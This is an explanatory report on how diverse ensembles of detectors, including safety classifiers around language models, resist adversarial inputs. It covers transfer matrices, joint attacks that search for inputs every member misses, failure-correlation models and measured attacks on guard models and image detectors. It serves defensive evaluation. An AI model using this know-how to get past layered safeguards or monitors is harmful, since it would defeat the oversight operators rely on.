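# Defence diversity and adversarial robustness in ensembles of detectors

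## Detectors, ensembles and the two properties

A detector is a component that examines an input, an output or an action and either raises an alarm or lets it pass. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners and the classifiers that check a language model's prompts and responses. Operators often combine the verdicts of several detectors into one decision, because one detector may catch what another misses. Such a group of detectors is called an ensemble.

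An attacker can design an input to fool a detector, often with an optimisation program that tries many small changes and keeps those that lower the alarm score. An ensemble has diversity if its members catch attacks built to fool one another. Robustness is a detector's ability to withstand attacks aimed at itself. Diversity does not guarantee robustness, because a detector can catch nearly every attack aimed at the other members while missing almost all of those aimed at it.

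Advice on protecting language models tends to skip the question. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe that the security literature recommends stacking safeguards without having measured, for any pair of them, whether the two fail on different inputs. (A safeguard is a detector or any other protective component around a language model, including one that alters the prompt or the generation.)

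### Thresholds, false alarms and combined verdicts

Most detectors compute a score, such as the probability that an input is harmful, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless traffic. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm, and even a low rate matters because most traffic is harmless. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) gives an example from a suite of automatic checks on software builds. The best check fires on about one in four broken builds and fewer than 5% of good ones. If one build in ten is broken, it raises correct alarms on 2.7% of all builds and false alarms on 4.3%, so most of its alarms are false.

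An ensemble of detectors needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. Suppose three detectors score an input at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. Under the any-alarm rule, the ensemble blocks the input because one score is above the threshold. A majority vote lets it pass, two to one, and so does averaging, since the mean score is 0.4. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists other rules, such as the median and the weighted average. A designer can also train a model to combine the scores. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), for example, feeds five scores from three image detectors into a set of decision trees.

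The any-alarm rule is the natural choice against an attacker, because the attacker must then get past every member at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, express the rule by setting the ensemble's score to the maximum of its members' scores. But the rule also raises more false alarms than a single member would. If seven members each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, a harmless input passes all seven with probability 0.99⁷, or about 0.932, so the ensemble stops about 6.8% of harmless traffic.

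*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the general formula for an ensemble's false-positive rate. If the members have false-positive rates f₁ to fₖ and their false alarms are independent, the ensemble's rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ). Without independence, it lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates, which is between 1% and 7% for the seven members, each at 1%. To hold the whole ensemble at 1%, an operator has to run each independent member at about 0.14%, which makes each member miss more attacks.

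Comparisons of small and large ensembles often don't adjust the alarm thresholds as classifiers are added. Leong took 49 attack inputs that a first classifier scored as safe and compared its scores with those of three others, counting a large gap as an alarm. Adding the best single classifier flagged 46 of the 49 inputs, while adding the best pair or all three flagged 48. Because the thresholds were fixed, the two extra detections came with a higher false-positive rate, and Leong therefore presents the figures as an upper bound.

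A false-positive rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one safeguard to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. With that safeguard in place, 26% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones went unanswered, compared with 8% without any safeguard.

Majority voting produces far fewer false positives. If three independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, a majority of them will wrongly flag about 0.03%. But majority voting also makes the attacker's job easier, since fooling two of the three is enough.

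### Direct, transferred and joint attacks

Any claim about robustness must specify the attacker's aim and budget. The aim might be to get a harmful request answered. The budget limits what the attacker may change, for instance how far an image may depart from the original. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness by the worst case. It takes the most damaging change the budget allows for each starting input and averages the damage over those inputs. Ordinary testing cannot measure this, because an attacker needs only one failure and random trials can easily miss a rare one. A system that fails once in a billion random trials will survive a million of them more than 99.9% of the time.

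Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run the strongest attack they can devise and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim without being stopped. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the attack fails, a different one might still succeed.

What the attack aims at decides what its success rate means:

- A direct attack uses knowledge of the detector on which the researcher then scores it. (The literature calls this an adaptive attack.)
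- A transferred attack has one detector as its target, and the researcher scores it on another.
- A joint attack has the assembled ensemble as its target.

A single detector's robustness is how well it withstands direct attacks. Ensemble robustness is how well the ensemble withstands joint attacks, and diversity is how well its members catch attacks crafted against other members. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish ensemble diversity, meaning independent failures and weakly correlated errors, from ensemble robustness, meaning resilience to unseen inputs, including adversarial ones.

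The evidence is mixed on whether detectors that work differently also fail differently. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the least diverse pair in the system is, as expected, two versions of one image detector that share an architecture. But Leong tested four text classifiers and found no clear advantage for pairs from different model families, and the largest average gap between two classifiers' scores under attack was within a family. Four models are too few to settle the question, and a gap in scores is only one sign of diversity, but an operator who wants to claim diversity still has to measure it rather than infer it from the detectors' designs.

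### The transfer matrix

The usual tool is a table with one row for each detector attacked and one column for each detector scored. Each cell gives the attack success rate. Here is an example with invented figures for three detectors.

| Attack aimed at | Scored on A | Scored on B | Scored on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| B | 75% | 95% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The diagonal shows success rates of 90%, 95% and 85% for direct attacks. An attacker who targets any one of the three detectors nearly always succeeds, so none of them is robust. The other cells show the results for transferred attacks, which differ between pairs. B stops only a fifth of the attacks meant for A, so it adds little protection to A, while C stops 95% of them. A and C are therefore a highly diverse pair, even though neither is robust.

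If we replace C with a detector D that has the same off-diagonal cells but 30% on the diagonal, D adds exactly as much diversity as C did but is much harder to beat. We could not tell C from D using transferred attacks alone.

Published matrices do not all use this layout. He and colleagues, for example, put the attacked detector in the columns. Researchers also summarise a pair's behaviour with the correlation of misses (φ), which is 0 when two detectors' misses have no association and 1 when they miss exactly the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that φ can mislead when each detector faces its own custom-built prompt, because it then measures whether the same harmful requests can get past both detectors using different prompts. An ensemble receives one prompt, and the rate at which both members miss that prompt can be low even when φ is high.

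The matrix does not show the result of a joint attack. Suppose A, B and C work together under the any-alarm rule. An attack aimed at A must also get past C, so it beats the ensemble at most 5% of the time. The ceiling is 10% for attacks aimed at B and 5% for those aimed at C. An operator who replays all three sets of attacks against the ensemble will see it stop at least 90% of each set, but none of those attackers was trying to beat the ensemble.

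### Where an attack lands and where it could have landed

An attacker can produce different versions of a starting case, such as one harmful request, within a budget. Among the versions that would achieve the attacker's aim if nothing stopped them, E(A) is the set that gets past detector A, and E(C) is the set that gets past detector C. A direct attack on A searches for a member of E(A) and stops when it finds a good one. The cell for "aimed at A, scored on C" records whether that input is also in E(C).

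A value of 5% therefore means that the optimiser found a point outside E(C) in 19 cases out of 20. The overlap between E(A) and E(C) could still have been large in every one of those cases, because the optimiser's objective did not reward finding points in it. A joint attack searches for points in the overlap directly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, attacked one image classifier and tested the same attacks on a second. With an ordinary optimiser, the attacks succeeded 99.61% of the time on the first model and 74.78% on the second. They then changed the optimiser's goal to fooling the first model but not the second. Success on the first model barely changed, at 99.55%, while success on the second fell to 1.24%. The models and the overlap between their weaknesses had not changed, so anyone who saw only the 1.24%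 would have wrongly concluded that the pair was extremely diverse.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure real overlaps between classifiers of handwritten digits. They counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change to an image fools a network. On average, about 44 directions fooled their first network, and about 25 of those also fooled a second. Random changes drawn from the space that the directions span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. Two convolutional networks shared only about 2 out of 15 directions, but random changes of this kind still fooled them in 80% and 63% of cases, respectively.

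*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an earlier study of larger image classifiers, helps to explain how this can happen. The directions in which small changes raise each model's error fastest are almost perpendicular from one model to the next, so two optimisers start in unrelated directions. But the decision boundaries they reach line up closely. A 2024 survey, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, still lists overlapping regions as one explanation for transfer, along with the idea that different models learn similar features.

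Vulnerabilities do not always overlap, however. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a variant of the digit data on which attacks do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both are easy to attack directly. They concluded that it may be possible to defend against transferred attacks even when a model is vulnerable to direct ones. In this report's terms, they saw value in diversity even without robustness.

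The evidence for text detectors is thinner. Leong took 50 attacks that had defeated a small classifier built on the DeBERTa language model and tested them on Llama Guard 3, a much larger guard model. None got past it, although some lowered its estimate that the text was unsafe from about 0.99 to 0.81. Leong ran no joint attack on that pair, so the size of the overlap is unknown. A joint attack on two versions of one DeBERTa classifier got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first scored as unsafe, while attacks aimed at only one version did so on 1 in 6. The two runs were tiny and used different prompts, so they are weak evidence about the difference in rates, but they show that a joint attack can find inputs in the overlap.

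### Two inequalities

Two facts follow from the picture with no measurement at all, provided the attacker's aim and budget stay fixed.

The diagonal cell of a transfer matrix, which records the direct attack, should be the largest in its column. The best possible direct attack on detector A succeeds whenever E(A) is not empty. If a transferred input gets past A, then E(A) contains at least that input, so the best direct attack would have succeeded too. Carlini and colleagues make the general point that attacks with full access are a "strict super-set" of attacks without it, so they should never do worse.

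A larger value elsewhere in the column indicates a weak direct attack rather than a strange detector, since the attacker could have submitted the transferred input instead. This column check is easy to run, and published work fails similar checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined an image defence called Sabre and found that, in the original evaluation, the defended model had survived a 100-step attack more often than a one-step attack. The evaluation also contained no adaptive attack, and a change to one line of code broke the defence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) flags another published result in which attacks tailored to a defence did worse than untailored ones.

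Small violations should be interpreted more cautiously. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, attacks aimed at a text filter succeeded against it 68% of the time, while attacks aimed at other safeguards succeeded against it up to 78% of the time. Each cell covers 100 prompts from a single run, so chance may explain part of the gap. The sensible fix is to count results per case, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for attack results in general. The detector fails on a case if any available attack beats it, including transferred attacks.

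The other inequality is that the best joint attack on an ensemble can do no better than the best attack on its strongest member. Under the any-alarm rule, an input passes only if every member lets it pass, so the inputs that evade an ensemble of A, B and C are the overlap of E(A), E(B) and E(C). If that overlap contains something, each of the three sets does too. In the invented matrix, if the diagonal figures are the best possible, a joint attack on A, B and C succeeds at most 85% of the time. With D in place of C, the limit drops to 30%.

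This strongest-member bound is an upper bound with no matching lower bound. The three sets might share nothing, which would make the ensemble unbeatable even though each member is weak alone. Or they might overlap so much that the other members add almost nothing to the strongest. He et al. found something close to this second case for three image detectors, where beating the ensemble took only slightly more image distortion than beating its strongest member. Against a joint attack, the diversity that matters is how small this overlap is, and the off-diagonal cells are only a rough guide to it.

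The bound can also reveal a weak attack. An input that evades the ensemble evades every member, so if the joint attack has a higher measured success rate than the direct attack on some member, the attack on that member was too weak. A joint success rate well below the bound is harder to interpret, because the sets of inputs that evade each member may overlap little or the search may have been poor.

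One of the bound's two conditions is that the ensemble uses the any-alarm rule; majority voting breaks the bound. Attacks aimed at B in the matrix get past B 95% of the time and past A 75% of the time, so at least 70% of them get past both. Under majority voting, A and B then outvote D, so adding these two weak detectors to D raises the share of attacks missed from at most 30% to at least 70%.

The members must also leave one another's input unchanged. Some safeguards around language models rewrite the prompt or change how the model generates text, so the safeguards that run after them receive different input. E(A) measured in isolation is then no longer the right set for A inside the ensemble. Alotaibi and Ahmed observed this effect on harmless prompts. When they ran seven safeguards one at a time, at least one of them caused a refusal on 60% of the prompts. The assembled stack refused 83%,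 including 23 prompts out of 100 that no safeguard had refused alone.

### What the attacker can reach

The attacker's access determines which cells of the matrix matter. An attacker with full knowledge has the detectors' code and parameters and can mount direct and joint attacks. To assess robustness against that attacker, the operator needs the diagonal cells and the results of a joint attack, and the off-diagonal cells are nearly irrelevant.

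The attacker at the other end has no access to the detectors before the real attempt, and works on a substitute model in the hope that the result transfers. Diversity helps most against this attacker. The protection depends on how much the substitute differs from the members, which the attacker can partly control. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows how a model's owner trained it but lacks the parameters, and who trains a copy the same way. The closer the copy, the more the outcome resembles that of an attack with full knowledge. If the attacker has a good copy of A, the operator therefore depends on the rest of A's row.

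Attackers who can only send queries and read the answers fall in between. If each answer is the ensemble's combined verdict, a patient attacker can search the overlap without knowing how many members there are. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers that use only the final label often rival the best attacks with full access, though they need many more queries. More than 100,000 queries is not unusual for attacks without access to the model's internals. A query limit is therefore part of the defence, and a claim of robustness against such an attacker should include the limit.

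The gap between these attackers can be wide. Leong's best pair caught 48 of 49 inputs from an attacker who did not know that any further classifier existed. An attacker who had the parameters of two classifiers got past both on 6 of 13 prompts. The experiments used different models and success criteria, so their results cannot be combined into a single curve.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the less informed attackers. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the adversary knows how the system works. They regard tests against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted through queries. A detector's parameters make a poor secret by that standard, because replacing them requires retraining and an attacker who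 can send enough queries can train an imitation.

However, many attackers do work from substitute models. Tramèr and colleagues raised the possibility that a model could stop transferred attacks even if direct attacks defeat it. This would help a good deal against such attackers, but only while their access stays limited. Liu and colleagues call early results for diverse ensembles promising, but those results assume an attacker who doesn't know the ensemble's strategy, structure or parameters. They are therefore evidence of diversity and don't measure the ensembles' robustness.

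## Independently written programs that failed together

Engineers were combining imperfect parts into more reliable systems long before anyone built ensembles of detectors, and in the 1970s software researchers applied the idea to programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. Nobody is trying to make these programs fail, so they offer a simple setting for studying how often redundant parts fail together.

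The case for the method assumes that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. By the 1980s, some safety-critical systems relied on this kind of reasoning. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed by too much, so it could not detect an error that both programs made.

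### A million tests of 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The set of tests was different for each program, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

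Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 output values per input with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

The programs' failures were far from independent, however. If they had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Shape of Code's blog post *reliability via n version programming* (2026) points out that the test's statistical approximation is poor for very rare failures, but that the gap is too large for this to matter.

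Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some shared failures came from a shared misunderstanding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that 180° counts as well as 0°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But a shared mistake does not always produce shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when precision is limited. Each of their programs failed between 71 and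 206 times because of this, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times. Inspecting code for common mistakes therefore cannot replace counting joint failures.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and were cautious about generalizing from it. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They advised holding off on using it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

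Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 100 million, so a million tests would almost certainly show no joint failures. But if the true joint rate were ten times higher, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing none.

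### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

A year before the experiment appeared in print, Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in which programs fail together too often even if their programmers never influence one another. The model gives each input a difficulty, θ, which is the probability that a newly written version will fail on it. Two versions written separately then both fail on that input with probability θ². The joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs:

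E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here E stands for the average, p is the average failure rate, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability p². The variance is the excess over that figure, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half of the inputs have a difficulty of 0.19 and the other half 0.01. The average failure rate is 10%, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1% of inputs. The actual rate is the average of 0.19² and 0.01², which is 1.81%. It is higher because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. If one version has failed, there is a 95% chance that the input came from the hard half, and the other version's chance of failing rises from 10% to 18.1%.

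Programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, but this may not fully explain the 1,255 joint failures. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Differences in difficulty matter beyond software too. Alotaibi and Ahmed had to account for them because some harmful requests to a language model are easier to get answered than others.

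Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the versions come from one pool of programmers and methods. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended it to versions produced by different methods, each with its own difficulty for every input. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties for two methods, the joint failure rate is

E[θ₁θ₂] = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance replaces the variance. It measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and unlike a variance it can be negative. If each method fails with probability 0.19 on its hard half of the inputs and 0.01 on its easy half, and the half that is hard for one is easy for the other, then two versions, one from each method, fail together on any input with probability 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%. This is about a fifth of the 1% expected under independence, although each method still fails on 10% of inputs.

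Only experiments can show whether real methods divide the work this neatly. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the covariance cannot be negative if both difficulties rise with a common underlying difficulty. But Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, cite experiments in which combining different procedures for finding software faults worked better than independence would predict. They add that designers have no clear guide to how much improvement to expect from using different methods.

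### Measuring a particular pair

The difficulty models average over programs that someone might write. An operator with two finished detectors needs the joint miss rate of that pair. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation of misses, the quantity introduced earlier as φ. The formula is an exact identity as long as both detectors see the same inputs. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of attacks, while multiplying the two miss rates, as some safety claims do, would give 1%.

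Even at a correlation of 0.5, a second detector nearly halves the number of attacks that get through. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second detector reduces the ensemble's misses whenever it blocks an attack that the first lets through.

When misses are rare, φ can be low even if two programs share far more failures than independence predicts. In Knight and Leveson's data, the least reliable Virginia program shared 325 failures with the Irvine program mentioned above. That is roughly 150 times the number expected under independence, which is about two, but φ for this pair is only 0.22. φ also cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. All 323 failures of another Virginia program coincided with failures of the Irvine program, but φ for that pair is 0.59 because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other inputs.

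For the related problem of one model checking another's code for flaws, Ghanem recommends dividing the observed joint failure rate by the product of the individual failure rates. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. When failures are rare, the ratio reveals overlap that φ understates.

Kuncheva and Whitaker catalogued many other measures in 2003, including four for pairs of classifiers. One is the correlation of errors, φ. The double-fault rate is the share of cases that both members get wrong, and the disagreement measure is the share that exactly one gets wrong. The Q-statistic runs from −1 to 1 and, like φ, is 0 when errors are independent. If both members get r cases right and w cases wrong, while only the first gets x wrong and only the second gets y wrong, then Q = (rw − xy)/(rw + xy).

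Here are the four measures for three invented pairs of detectors, each tested on 1,000 attacks.

| Pair | Missed by both | Missed by one only | Double-fault rate | Disagreement | φ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10%, independently | 10 | 180 | 1% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Each misses 10%, with correlated misses | 55 | 90 | 5.5% | 9% | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Each misses 1%, on identical attacks | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

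Under the any-alarm rule, the independent pair and the identical pair let through the same number of attacks, although only the independent pair is diverse. Kuncheva and Whitaker found that diversity tracks an ensemble's accuracy only imperfectly. One reason, shown in the table, is that φ, Q and the disagreement measure don't reflect how good the members are. The double-fault rate does, because it is the miss rate of a two-member ensemble under the any-alarm rule, but for that reason it is not a pure measure of diversity.

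### Programs written by language models

N-version programming has remained rare because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. Language models can now produce versions cheaply, and two groups have used them to re-examine whether versions fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a rerun of the anti-missile experiment with coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to write and test code. The agents received the original specification. Twenty-three models each attempted the task in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

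Programs often failed together even when they were written in different programming languages. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from one geometric shortcut. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

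Majority voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tested every possible trio of programs and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But a single bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and voting easily corrects for one bad program, though not for a mistake that two of the three share. Almost a third of the trios failed on at least one input, and those trios failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that voting removed most of the scattered errors but left one common error almost untouched.

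In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then checked whether the remaining programs failed the same further tests. On an average problem, the failures of 66% of program pairs overlapped significantly more than independence predicts. For edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure was 72%. Part of that increase may come from the larger number of edge-case tests, since more tests make an overlap easier to detect.

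The overlap limited the gain from voting. The chance of passing every test for a problem rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a majority vote among five, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, below the 0.98 that the stronger model scored on its own.

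These figures are ambiguous in the same way as the original experiment's results. Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the measured overlap may be Eckhardt and Lee's effect, in which hard inputs cause failures in programs that have nothing else in common. But voting helped less when the programs came from one model than when they came from several, which suggests that shared tendencies matter as well as difficulty.

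Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, and most of them came from the same flawed approach. The programs looked diverse because the same flaw made them fail on different inputs. Someone who understood the flaw might be able to construct inputs that make many of them fail at once.

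### When an attacker chooses the input

The joint failure rates above are all averages over inputs that a tester drew at random or wrote without aiming at any particular program, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make the programs fail. In the example with two halves, an attacker who can recognise the hard half and draws only from it nearly doubles the joint failure rate, from 1.81% to 0.19², or 3.61%. To do this, the attacker only has to know what programmers tend to get wrong and needs no knowledge of the programs themselves.

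An attacker gains much more from knowing the finished detectors. θ is a probability because nobody has written the version yet. Once two deterministic detectors are fixed, an input either gets past both or it doesn't. An attacker who finds one input that both miss can reuse it and succeed every time. That attacker would need only one of the two inputs in a million that made eight programs fail in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

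Perfect independence would less than double the work of an attacker who tries random inputs and learns whether each one got through. With a joint miss rate of 1%, as under independence, the attacker's chance of finding a shared miss passes 50% after 69 attempts. At 1.81%, it does so after 38. An optimiser that learns from each attempt would usually need fewer attempts in both cases.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, which some security specialists doubt, because the defender is still uncertain about when the next successful attack will come, whatever the attacker intends. They compare this with software faults, where a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. They accept that attacks differ in one important way, since intruders who have found a hole may exploit it intensively until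 someone fixes it. They therefore focus mainly on new intrusions, and suggest the average time to the first successful one as a simple measure of security.

This defence of probability is sound, but the miss rates and the correlation in the identity still apply only to one particular mix of inputs. Ghanem likewise defines independence as a property of a pair under a given distribution of cases. If attackers change the mix, a pair that was nearly independent in testing may not be so in use.

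Littlewood and Strigini separate three ways of seeking diversity, which differ in the best result they can hope for:

- Separation keeps the development teams apart so that they do not pass on their misunderstandings. At best, it produces independent failures.
- Forced diversity makes the teams use different methods, such as different algorithms. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this can bring joint failures below the rate under independence, and in theory to zero.
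- Tailored diversity makes each layer of defence strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. The ideal is again zero joint failures, though they expect some leakage in practice.

Tailoring comes closest to what an ensemble needs against an attacker, but the designer has to know which threats get past each layer. Direct attacks on a detector reveal only some of these threats.

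Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues (2020) warn in *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of diversity as a design principle, that diversity is effective only when each component is sufficiently secure by itself. This is not strictly true, because two weak detectors with no blind spots in common would together stop every attack. But it is reasonable practical advice, because the more attacks each detector misses, the harder it is to keep their misses from overlapping. If each of two detectors misses more than half of the possible attacks, some attacks must get past both.

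## Three image detectors joined into one

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues ran a test comparable to Knight and Leveson's, but with an attacker who chose inputs to make the system fail. The system was three detectors of manipulated images joined under the any-alarm rule. The detectors are long out of date, but the experiment included direct, transferred and joint attacks on the same three detectors, and it is still the clearest measured example of an ensemble with some diversity and almost no robustness.

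### Adversarial images and distortion

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The classifier in this experiment sorts images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes such as airplane and truck. By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had mostly failed, and many researchers tried to detect them instead, so that a system could reject them or ask a person to look.

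Distortion measures the size of the alteration. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, with each value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each stored as one of 256 levels. Changing about 790 of them by one level gives a distortion of 0.11, which nobody would notice.

He and colleagues set no upper limit on distortion. Their optimiser searches for the smallest alteration that fools the classifier without setting off the detector. A detector can therefore help by making the search fail, or by making the attacker accept more distortion.

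### What the three detectors examine

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from originals, using the images themselves as input. They reported accuracy above 99% and found that the network withstood a second round of attack. But according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they also found that a detector trained on alterations of one size can miss alterations of another size, especially smaller ones.

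In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the middle layers of the classifier, so that it examines the classifier's internal representation of the image. When the attacker had access only to the classifier, the detector was more than 80% accurate against any attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. When the attacker also had access to the detector, the detector's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training the detector against that attacker raised its accuracy above 70%. The version that He and colleagues tested appears to be the one without this extra training, and they do not mention the training.

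Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector that uses the classifier's last hidden layer. If the classifier labels an image as a truck, the detector checks how close the image's representation in that layer is to those of the trucks in the training data, and flags the image if it lies in a sparse region. They also proposed a second signal, which measures how much the network's outputs vary when random parts of it are switched off. With both signals, they reported scores of 85–93%, where guessing would score 50%. In their combined detector, He and colleagues used only the first signal.

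### What each detector catches of the others' attacks

He and colleagues built attacks against each detector separately and measured how often those attacks fooled the other two. The table shows their figures converted to catch rates. The last column follows from the other three and is not in their paper.

| Attack aimed at | Gong's detector catches | Metzen's detector catches | Feinman's detector catches | The ensemble must catch |
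|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 0% | 57% | 4% | 57–61% |
| Metzen's detector | 49% | 0% | 8% | 49–57% |
| Feinman's detector | 79% | 82% | 0% | 82–100% |

The limits in the last column work like those for an ensemble's false-positive rate. For attacks aimed at Gong's detector, the lower limit is the best member's 57%. The upper limit is the sum, 57% + 4% = 61%, which the ensemble reaches only if no two members catch the same attack. In general, if the members catch shares c₁ to cₖ of a set of attacks, the ensemble catches a share C with

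max(c₁, …, cₖ) ≤ C ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₖ)

In the last row, the rates add up to 161%, so the upper limit on the ensemble's detection rate is 100%. If Gong's and Metzen's detectors caught attacks independently, the ensemble would catch about 96% of that set. The true figure is probably lower, because both are neural networks trained in much the same way.

The zeros on the diagonal mean that no member is robust. Diversity is uneven. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each catch about half of the attacks aimed at the other. Feinman's catches almost nothing and adds at most 4 percentage points to the first row and 8 to the second.

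*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) explains the weakness of Feinman's detector, which assumes that adversarial images land in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical of their new class than the original images did of their own, so the detector failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

If Feinman's detector rarely flags anything, an attack aimed at it is almost the same as an ordinary attack on the classifier. The 79% and 82% in the last row are then roughly the rates at which Gong's and Metzen's detectors catch ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner reported a similar rate, 81%, for Metzen's detector against ordinary attacks.

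However, their detector also raised false alarms on 28% of unaltered images. Gong's method needed a false-positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks. He et al. report no false-positive rate for their ensemble, in which each detector raises an alarm when it estimates the probability of an attack at above one half. At Carlini and Wagner's settings, the ensemble would block at least 40% of harmless images, and about 57% if the false alarms were independent. That is too many for a working system, so even the modest catch rates in the table overstate how useful the detectors are.

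### The joint attack

He et al. then attacked the whole ensemble. They treated the classifier and its detectors as a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", for any image that at least one detector flagged. They used an optimiser to search for images that this combined classifier would put in the wrong one of the original ten classes.

The attack worked and needed a distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier without detectors. The increase is 60% according to He and colleagues and 64% when calculated from these two figures, a difference that rounding can explain. In the earlier example, the attacker would have to change about 2,100 colour values by one level instead of 790.

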